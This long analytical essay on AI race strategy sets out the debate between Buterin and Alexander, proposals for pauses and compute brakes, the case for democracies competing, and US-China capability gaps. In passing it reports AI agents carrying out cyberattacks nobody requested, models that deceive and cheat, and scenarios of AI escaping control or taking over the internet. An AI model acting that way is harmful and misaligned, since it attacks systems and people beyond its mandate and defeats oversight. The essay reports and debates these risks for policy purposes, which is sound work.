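Buterin takes his main test from several essays Alexander wrote in the 2010s, which urged people to show restraint towards their political opponents. He reduces them to the rule that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. This rule is close to the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative.

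One of those essays, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, it works better for people who are right. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone, so a good cause that relies on them can win only by coincidence. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this standard because a lead in AI goes to whoever has the most chips, money and talent, and having these doesn't show that someone has good values.

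He also cites a Chinese podcast about the Bitcoin block size war, a bitter dispute over how much data each block of transactions should hold. The podcast describes two good ideals, each with loyal believers, in a conflict where only one can survive. Buterin asks whether the average human conflict is like this. If so, people who show their opponents no mercy because they know they are right will often be attacking something just as worthwhile, and their behaviour will look much like selfishness to everyone else.

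At least one researcher on the Chinese side of the AI race thinks this way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which went viral in September 2026. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to match him at this within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build their models anyway, and because he wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic in control. His reasoning closely resembles Plan C, with Anthropic as the danger, though a single blog post is weak evidence about Chinese AI companies and even weaker evidence about the Chinese government.

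Companies in the same country could reason this way too. EconoTimes reports Buterin as saying that if several of them followed Plan C, each might come to see the others' faster development or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. Plan C needs the leading company to be well ahead, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model even a strong team takes risks when a rival is close behind. That lead is likely to be smaller if more companies adopt Plan C.

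Buterin judges a strategy by what happens if everyone adopts it, whereas Alexander asks what to do once the others have made their choice. In a prisoner's dilemma between two states, racing fails Buterin's test because both end up worse off than if both had been careful. But neither state gains by slowing down alone, so Buterin and Alexander can both be right about the same game.

The result of the test also depends on how one describes the strategy. "Race to stay ahead of people you distrust" clearly fails. But Alexander recommends something closer to "seek a mutual pause, and race only if nobody will agree to one". If everyone sincerely followed that rule and could check that the others were following it, they would all pause. Buterin would then have to object that people who are confident in their own side tend to decide too early that bargaining has failed, and that their preparations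 for racing help to make it fail. This is plausible and fits the security dilemma, but it is a claim about how people behave and does not follow from the moral rule.

### Who belongs to the coalition?

Buterin blames the appeal of both crude and refined jingoism on a change among people in the San Francisco Bay Area who think about AI. He says they have gone from being "large-coalition" to "small-coalition". Roughly, a large-coalition strategy means seeking terms that almost everyone could accept, while a small-coalition strategy depends on a trusted few getting ahead of everyone else.

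Buterin cites open-source software, internet protocols that anyone can use without permission, and decentralised cryptography as examples of the older attitude. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his complaint that debates about AI are increasingly about which companies, countries or elites should control it. He also expects a small coalition to keep shrinking, because protecting a lead rewards secrecy and tighter control and gives members reasons to trust fewer and fewer people.

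The people outside would include most of the world. Buterin notes that the big AI companies' plans for sharing their wealth focus on people in their own countries. People elsewhere would have no legally binding claim to that wealth. This is close to Hogarth's worry about customer states, though Buterin applies it even to companies that mean well. Even if an American company made AI perfectly safe and shared its profits with every American, a farmer in Kenya would still depend on its generosity.

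A small coalition does have a practical advantage, because two or three companies can agree on a pause more easily than two hundred governments can, and they may need to do so within weeks. The open-source projects that Buterin admires could safely let anybody join because a careless newcomer could do only limited damage. If superintelligence is as dangerous as he describes in the more alarming of his two forecasts, a coalition of everyone would include people who would misuse superintelligence.

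### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's alternative goes back to his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, where he welcomed most technological progress but treated AI as a special danger and opposed putting it in the hands of one trusted group. He reported that in nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it. The respondents were people who saw a cryptocurrency founder's posts, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Still, many of his readers preferred delay, an option left out when the choice is between racing and accepting someone else's monopoly.

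The essay proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc: speeding up the technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. Buterin thinks the balance between attack and defence affects politics as well as safety. He argues that a seafaring island power is more likely to value trade, freedom and openness to foreigners, while people on the Mongolian steppe, where attack was easy, had to conquer or be conquered. He wants technology to make the world more like the island.

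He applied the idea in July 2025 to *AI 2027*, a forecast of runaway AI progress that Alexander had helped write. He objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. If defences improved too, being first would be worth less, and so would a plan that depends on the right people being first. In February 2026 he objected to the phrase "work on AGI" for a related reason. He said it gives no direction and suggests doing something that somebody else would do two months later anyway, where the main difference is who ends up on top.

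In his 2026 essay, Buterin combines distributed defences with public access to models, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. The checks would let outsiders confirm what a company or a computer had done. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights (its trained parameters) between countries. A model is useless without most of its weights, so no single government or company could run it. This would give several countries a share of control without letting everyone download the model. But whoever trains the model could keep a full copy, so the countries would have to supervise the training as well.

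### Open weights help attackers too

Buterin sympathizes with companies that publish their models' weights, including Chinese companies. American companies accuse some of them of "distillation attacks", which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, but he finds it hard to take the label seriously. He also objects to judging all open-weight companies alike. In his view, public weights reduce the advantage of closed companies, give more people access to defensive tools, and protect users from being cut off, as foreign customers were when the US government blocked access to Fable.

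However, attackers can download the same weights. A company can monitor a closed model for misuse and ban users, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Defenders are also often slower, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find it, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it.

This problem became more concrete in the week after Buterin's essay, when the US government and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, took the episode as a warning that AI will break things in ways nobody had considered. He thinks some of the consequences could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. On this view, the lead gives defenders time to repair their systems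 before everyone has the tools to attack them. The episode is also awkward for Buterin because his cryptographic checks are only as strong as the mathematics behind them, which AI is getting better at attacking.

Buterin could answer that whoever holds a closed lead in AI protects only those they choose to help, and has the best offensive tools in the meantime. He has also said that a field in which attackers have the advantage is not in itself a failure. This is fairly convincing for software, since a city can survive a bad week of hacking, but much less so for biology, where one successful attack could kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine.

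If superintelligence is near, open-weight companies that stay close behind the frontier pose a further problem because they reduce the time a leader could spend on safety. This is one reason Plan C needs as large a lead as possible. These companies would also reduce the time gained by any pause that left them out. Someone who held the milder of Buterin's two forecasts could support open weights without much worry, but someone who held the other would want at least some limit on what companies may publish. The sandbox seems to suit that second view better than open release does.

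### A brake on computing

Buterin has also proposed a way to slow everyone down at once. In a January 2025 essay, *d/acc: one year later*, he first recommended making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it causes. If that proved too weak, he favoured temporarily limiting industrial-scale computing to give people time to prepare. The limit could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

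One version of the brake would work through hardware. Each large AI machine would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so the three bodies could not switch off a rival's computers without switching off everyone else's.

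This design addresses one of the main fears in a race, that only honest people will observe a pause. It also passes Buterin's own test, because it treats every side alike. But since the machines would need all three signatures, any one of the bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. A government that took control of one of them, or coerced it, could threaten to do this. And a country that made its own chips could leave the device out.

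Only governments could inspect data centres, punish cheats and make chip makers install such a device. This is in tension with Buterin's distrust of concentrated power. In March 2026 he publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk and to which he had given a very large amount of cryptocurrency in 2021. He objected to its turn towards large-scale political campaigning, which he feared could lead to authoritarian solutions. Yet a worldwide rule on AI hardware would probably require a great deal of such campaigning.

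People inside the AI companies also think they need the state's help. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. They asked only one government, whereas the signatures in Buterin's scheme would come from international bodies. But his scheme would probably need the US government's support too, since most of the leading chip designers are American.

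The tension is not quite a contradiction, because Buterin wants to limit what governments can do with the brake. A rule that stops everyone or no one leaves less room for abuse than a licence that officials can grant or refuse to each company. He would still have to trust governments to build the brake as designed.

### When bargaining fails

Alexander replied to Buterin on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that people should then press whichever side they think is better to "unilaterally surrender".

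He offers several analogies. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army or arms makers to stop supplying it. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any country should do so while its enemies keep theirs. He dislikes Twitter but stays on it because the dishonest people would dominate if all the honest ones left.

These examples show that it can be right to take part in something one wishes did not exist. They fit AI less well in that a badly built superintelligence might cause a catastrophe no matter which side built it. A Ukrainian shell does not threaten to destroy Ukraine along with everyone else, and a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them.

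Pace offers different analogies that include this danger. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction in order to seize power before a rival does. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels or the rival country should then reward the other party or stop it too.

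The answer seems obvious partly because Pace has put the reader in charge of a government that can stop both groups. Nobody has that power over the world's AI companies, and the people in Alexander's analogies can only stay or leave. Pace's last example is closer to their position. An employee works at a safety company that decides to build a doomsday device, on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's and slightly smarter about safety. Here too, most readers will want the employee to quit. Alexander would presumably ask what happens if the competitor then finishes its device.

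In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) gives a more practical version of Alexander's worry. He argues that a company can pay for extra monitoring and delay models that look risky only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, he expects the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes a pause now seem less urgent. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.) His argument assumes that a company with a comfortable lead will use it to improve safety, which Buterin doubts.

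### Stopping on condition

Most of this exchange treats stopping as permanent, which AI safety researcher Irving (2026) calls a straw man in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. Irving says Alexander admits this deep in his post. Irving describes a pause that one company could start alone. The company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps also stopped its smaller experiments on capabilities. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves the affected staff to alignment and products, and offers to work out stricter terms with other companies and countries. If nobody follows, it resumes training.

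Such a pause would partly answer both Buterin and Alexander. It passes Buterin's test, because if every company tried it they would all stop. It also avoids the surrender that Alexander objects to, because the company risks only the lead it loses while waiting. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, players tended to copy their opponent's last move, which gives a little support to the idea that other companies might follow. But those players could see each other's choices after every round, while an AI company would have to judge from rumours, job advertisements and new models whether its rivals had stopped.

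Alexander would prefer companies to promise to stop if others do. Irving doubts that getting such a promise is always easier than persuading one company to pause. To keep the promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. The same problem affects the end of Irving's own pause, when the company has to decide whether the others have failed to follow. But announcing a pause is at least a visible first step, unlike making a conditional promise.

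Mowshowitz stands between the two. He agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for Plan A to fail, and considers this the strongest point in *Against SURA*. But he expects moderate forms of SURA to help on balance, perhaps even under Plan C. Buterin does not insist on SURA either. According to EconoTimes, he presents quitting and speaking out as one option for people who think frontier work is too dangerous, alongside quietly leaving the field or moving to work purely for the public good.

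Irving's proposal would be harder for a country to adopt than for a company. A company can stop and restart its own training runs, but the United States would have to bind several competing companies by law and then determine whether Chinese companies had also stopped. Officials who doubted they could determine this would have a reason not to adopt the proposal.

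## What is the case for competing?

People who want democracies to keep competing in AI make four arguments, though they often combine them. The first is that AI may decide who holds military power, so an authoritarian state that took the lead might keep it for good. The second is that a lead gives its holder time to slow down for safety without falling behind. The third is that rivals bargain only with a country that could win. The fourth is that nobody can yet check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, so a country that held back might be the only one to do so. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and not all of them support going faster.

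### A lead that might never end

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the military argument in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. He expected AGI by 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, once AI had taken over AI research. He compared the resulting military gap to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with better technology destroyed much of Iraq's large army while losing very few of its own soldiers. Lawfare pointed out at the time that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

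The argument has three premises. AI must become far better than people at designing weapons, breaking into computers and planning campaigns. The leader must be able to extend its lead faster than others can copy its advances. And existing weapons, especially nuclear ones, must be unable to deter the leader.

Amodei defends all three in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A government that controlled this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could direct millions of armed drones, break into almost any computer system, search everyone's conversations for signs of disloyalty and shape each citizen's opinions over many years. Each generation of AI would also help build the next, so the country in the lead might keep pulling further ahead.

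Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would stop such a government. Its AI might locate missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. The government might take over another country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without doing anything that clearly called for a nuclear response. It might also invade with drones, expecting its opponent's leaders to be unwilling to start a nuclear war in response. Amodei admits that all of this may be infeasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. He thinks other defences, such as counter-drones and better cybersecurity, would work only for a country with comparably powerful AI.

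American officials make a shorter version of the argument. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By September he was warning that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

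Bauschard objects that the argument skips steps between a Chinese lead in AI and Chinese domination. One country can have the best frontier model while another leads in robotics, manufacturing or cyber defence. Drones require minerals, factories and trained military units as well as software. He thinks a lead matters when it gives one side a specific capability that it can use on a large scale before the other can counter it. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. He would take that very seriously, but would not worry about a higher position on a leaderboard.

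Amodei's essay gives a partial answer. He worries about a lead in AI that can improve itself, which would last because it would grow. But he does not say how many months would be enough, and he acknowledges in his definition of powerful AI that the physical world may limit how fast it can act. A country with millions of brilliant AI drone designers could still need years to build the factories, and in that time its rivals might steal the AI or develop their own. The argument is therefore more convincing for cyberattack, surveillance and propaganda, which depend mostly on software, than for conquest by drone.

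Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. This is not quite fair, because Amodei says in the passage Bauschard quotes that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they didn't, they could dominate democracies militarily. But the first possibility does raise a problem for Amodei. If Chinese developers are likely to lose control of a superintelligence, the United States gains little by building one first unless it then persuades or forces them not to build theirs.

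Amodei worries that democracies could also misuse such power. He ranks democracies with leading AI second among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party. Like Katzke and Futerman, he fears that power could become concentrated within a democracy, because a handful of people might be able to run an army of drones. He would still arm democracies, but would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

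He also argues that a balance of power would not be enough, because several autocracies could each use AI to make themselves almost impossible to overthrow. An American lead would do little to prevent this, because a Chinese government with the world's second-best AI could still use it to monitor its own citizens. The only remedy would be to deny it powerful AI altogether, and Amodei thinks chip controls could do that for a few years at most.

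### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that only "a healthy lead" would give democracies a margin of error in the dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence. This is nearly the opposite of the critics' view that racing leaves no time for safety. A country with a two-year lead can stop when a test goes wrong without falling behind, which it could not do if its rival were only a few weeks away. The argument holds only if the lead is real, the leader is more careful than its rival, and it slows down when it needs to.

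Amodei has gradually built a plan on this argument. In January 2026 he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thought democracies could slow down slightly if they refused to sell China chips and chipmaking machines, which would give them a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully.

In September Amodei went further and called for AI companies to slow down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, calls this a reversal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in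 an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. But the slowdown among American companies would be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries, a phrase that Shultz (2026) criticises in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would overtake American companies if they slowed by more than that.

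Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Americans could stop for 12 months, or work at half speed for 24, before the Chinese drew level. But Amodei wants democracies to beat the autocracies "comfortably", so the Americans could not give up their whole lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even a strong team takes risks when the runner-up is close, which is another reason to keep some of the lead. If the Americans wanted to remain six months ahead, they could stop for only six months. They could slow down for longer if Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models, because the Chinese companies would then slow down too.

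The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

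A country can lengthen its lead by holding its rival back as well as by racing ahead, so this reasoning does not necessarily favour racing to the edge of danger and stopping there, which is roughly Plan C. In the following example, with invented numbers, the leader starts 24 months away from dangerous AI and its rival starts 30 months away.

| Plan | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Time available for safety |
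|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry on as before | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| The leader doubles its speed | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |
| Chip controls delay the rival by a year | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months |

Doubling the leader's speed and delaying the rival with chip controls each give the leader 18 months for safety work, if it stops just short of dangerous AI. If it doesn't stop, dangerous AI arrives a year earlier when the leader's speed is doubled, while chip controls leave the date unchanged. The safety argument therefore supports export controls and tight security more than it supports speed. But the example leaves out the rival's response, and a government that loses its supply of chips may well spend more on its own AI programme.

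### What would make the leader slow down?

A lead does nothing for safety if its holder uses it to go faster. Amodei answers this partly by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also describes a way to spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the policy. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

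Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that a company winning that competition should set the pace. When he wrote, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if its concern about safety were completely sincere, its shareholders would lose money from a long pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He considers even its best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he thinks getting other companies to copy them is too small a benefit to justify speeding everyone up.

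AI companies face some outside scrutiny. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with the evaluators. Evaluators can reveal that a company has broken a promise, which may embarrass it, but they cannot make it stop training a model.

A law could make American AI companies slow down together. Amodei's November essay proposes one that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and allow evaluators to work inside them. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Companies that profit from speed would no longer decide for themselves how fast to go, and each American company would be assured that the others had slowed down too.

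Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain why a coordinated slowdown was still far off in September. The companies had not agreed on what slowing down meant. It could mean limiting models' capabilities, computing power or the share of resources devoted to new models. They would then need a way to judge compliance, and the government would have to turn their agreement into law so that no company could defect. Leicht thought that if one major company refused to join, the risk could remain almost as high as before. President Trump was not interested, Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and some people argued that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

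Many supporters of competition don't want the leading country to slow down. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump's instincts over Amodei's plan. Anyone who expects the leading country to use its lead to work on safety has to explain how it would overcome such opposition at home.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take control of the leading companies and treat superintelligence as a national security project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Dubach, checks his forecasts against later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls were far from the security-minded response he had predicted. This is one man's record, but it is a reason for caution about any plan that depends on a government choosing to preserve its lead.

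The argument also depends on the more careful side having the lead. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers neglect the risk of losing control, and he denies that American companies are "carefully preventing" it. OpenAI had just disclosed six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. If both countries' developers are about equally careless, an American lead changes who might cause an accident without making one less likely. The lead could still help if American companies would use the extra time to improve safety and Chinese companies would not, but Amodei needs to show this.

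### Winning, and then what?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the winner would do. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year or two before China. China then knows that AGI is possible, can imitate or steal much of the method, and has an urgent reason to build its own. For perhaps a year, the United States has millions of AGIs and China has none.

Gwern considers several ways to use that year. The United States could launch cyberattacks on China's AI programme while it stayed ahead. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share or license its AGI to placate China. Or it could do nothing and enjoy rapid economic growth until Chinese AGIs arrived. Gwern suspects that people who favour racing have not chosen among these options and would not be willing to carry out the ones that might work. Gwern doesn't count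 asking the AGIs for a better idea as a plan, because they may only suggest something on the same list.

Gwern cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. It continued after the German threat had ended and gave the United States a nuclear monopoly, which encouraged other countries to build bombs too. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. An attack might have preserved the monopoly, despite the other problems with the idea, but Gwern says it was never going to happen.

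Amodei would presumably reply that the loser might never catch up, because the winner's AI would keep improving itself. He also writes that a coalition of democracies with superior AI could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses. However, self-improvement widens a lead only if the leader continues at full speed, and Amodei wants to put speed limits on that process. The leader must divide its time between extending its advantage and making its AI safer. A government that fully believed the argument about permanent military dominance would find it very hard to give up any of its lead for safety.

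A more modest answer to Gwern is that a country might compete only to avoid being a year behind. It would need enough AI to defend itself until everyone had the technology, but not a plan for victory. This is close to Bauschard's own position, since he wants democracies to keep enough capability to deter aggression. But it requires only keeping up with rivals, which a country can do without a large lead.

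### Bargaining from the front

Aschenbrenner thought only American leadership could realistically produce a nonproliferation regime, an international system to keep superintelligence from spreading to anyone who might misuse it. Under his plan, once it was clear that democracies would win, they would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. He expected China to accept because it would have no better option.

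This works only if a government that expects to win sees no point in an agreement, a government that expects to lose is ready to accept one, and the winner is still willing to offer it. The first condition is plausible, and it gives the United States a reason not to fall far behind.

But a government that expects to lose has options other than signing an agreement, including the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might also move against Taiwan if its leaders thought American companies were close to AGI.

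*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from this danger. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They accept that the United States and China are rivals, and they want the United States to make more of its own chips and strengthen its armed forces with AI. But they oppose a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, because they think rivals would see it as a threat to their survival and sabotage it, first with spying and covert cyberattacks, and as a last resort with physical attacks on data centres.

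Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that no state can seize superintelligence for itself because the others can wreck its project, which gives rivals a reason to negotiate even if one of them is ahead. They want governments to make the standoff more stable, partly by making clear which steps would provoke which responses and by building data centres far from cities.

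Their strategy also has a weakness, because a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. If the decisive advance were a better algorithm running in an ordinary data centre, a rival might notice it too late. A government might also misread its rival's progress and attack a project that was no threat. Still, they identify a serious flaw in Aschenbrenner's timing. He would offer his deal when an American victory was almost certain, which is also when China would have the strongest reason to attack. Aschenbrenner saw this danger and hoped that generous terms would remove it.

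The history of nuclear weapons gives his view little support. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. A better example for supporters of competition is the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles after NATO had begun deploying such missiles in Western Europe. It suggests that having something to trade helps, but none of these cases shows that a country has to be about to win.

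China would also have to believe the winner's promises. In his January essay, Amodei raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read it might reasonably wonder how long a promise of non-interference would last. At least one Chinese engineer, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, already does not trust Anthropic with a permanent lead, as Zhang reported.

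### Promises that nobody can check

The last argument, which does not depend on who would win, is that a country that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped may end up stopping alone. If the rival could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for a few months, that country may not get a second chance. In January Amodei wrote that he could not see how to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given the value of the technology and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement. Aschenbrenner thought that any agreement would be unstable in a close race, because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting.

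Amodei has since shifted his position slightly. In December he said he would support a pause in frontier development if it were verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He doubted that such a pause would last (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026) and preferred other ways of slowing AI worldwide, such as national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

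The factual premise is largely right. Singer says the science of verification is at an early stage and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. China's foreign ministry also dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks the ministry's position reflects current tensions with the United States and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

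This premise supports less than people often suppose. It is a good argument against stopping indefinitely and hoping that China does the same. It is not an argument against slowing down by less than the lead over China, as Amodei himself proposes, or against precautions that help a country whatever its rival does. For example, a company that gives outside evaluators access, or delays a model that has behaved dangerously, protects its own country first.

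How closely a country needs to check on its rival also depends on what it would lose if the rival cheated. In the stag hunts described earlier, a state had to be between 11 and 94 percent sure that its rival would cooperate, depending on the payoffs. In some areas the payoffs may already favour restraint. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want terrorists to cause a pandemic.

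Singer considers investment in verification critical. A government that says it would slow down if it could check on China can show that it means this by funding verification research. If it spends heavily on faster AI and almost nothing on verification, its condition will never be met, partly because of its own choices.

### If superintelligence is not close

All four arguments change if superintelligence is decades away, or if AI never improves itself at a runaway pace. The military argument would no longer be grounds for expecting a permanent advantage. Better technology would still help armies, and a country with weak cyber defences would still be in danger. That is enough to justify investment in defence, but rivals can erode an ordinary advantage, and being a year behind would not be fatal. The warning about surveillance barely changes, because a government does not need superintelligence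 to have AI read everyone's messages. Amodei also says he would refuse to sell China chips even if powerful AI were much further off, because he thinks China is determined to build its own chip industry anyway and sales would only help it in the meantime.

The safety argument depends most on when dangerous AI arrives. Chip controls can provide a buffer for a few years, until China makes enough advanced chips itself. That buffer could be extremely valuable if dangerous AI arrives within those years, but it will be long gone if dangerous AI arrives in 2045. Even then, a smaller benefit would remain, because defenders would still have extra time to repair software.

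The argument for having something to bargain with applies whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. Slower progress would probably make bargaining easier, because no government would fear that it had only months left to act.

Checking an agreement would be just as difficult technically, but mistakes would do less harm. If a country needed five years of secret work to gain a decisive advantage, inspectors who took a year to discover the cheating would still be in time, but they would be too late if it needed only three months.

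## Is there really a race, and is China running it?

When people say that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, they usually combine four claims: that Chinese companies are close behind American ones, that these companies want superintelligence, that the Chinese government is directing a push for it, and that each country speeds up because of the other. Any of these could be true without the rest. There is good evidence that Chinese companies are close behind, but very little evidence that the government is directing a push for superintelligence.

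### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually express the gap in months. They take a Chinese model, find an earlier American model that performs about as well, and count the time between the two releases.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made one of the most detailed comparisons. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine sets of problems in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a problem depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the problem's difficulty. Under this assumption, it used the results of many models to estimate an overall score for each.

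DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points on this scale multiply the odds of solving a problem by ten, so if DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance. DeepSeek's model was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, DeepSeek's model got 90 percent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, they got 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to, but they can't easily do that with a test they haven't seen.

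CAISI answers to a political appointee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. When its parent agency, NIST, announced CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Lutnick presented it as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". But for V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also reported that the Chinese model was cheaper to run than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests, a result that a propagandist would be unlikely to emphasise.

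Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a similar index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had compared models on 70 tests of specific hacking skills. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described a newer comparison of hacking skills.

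| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
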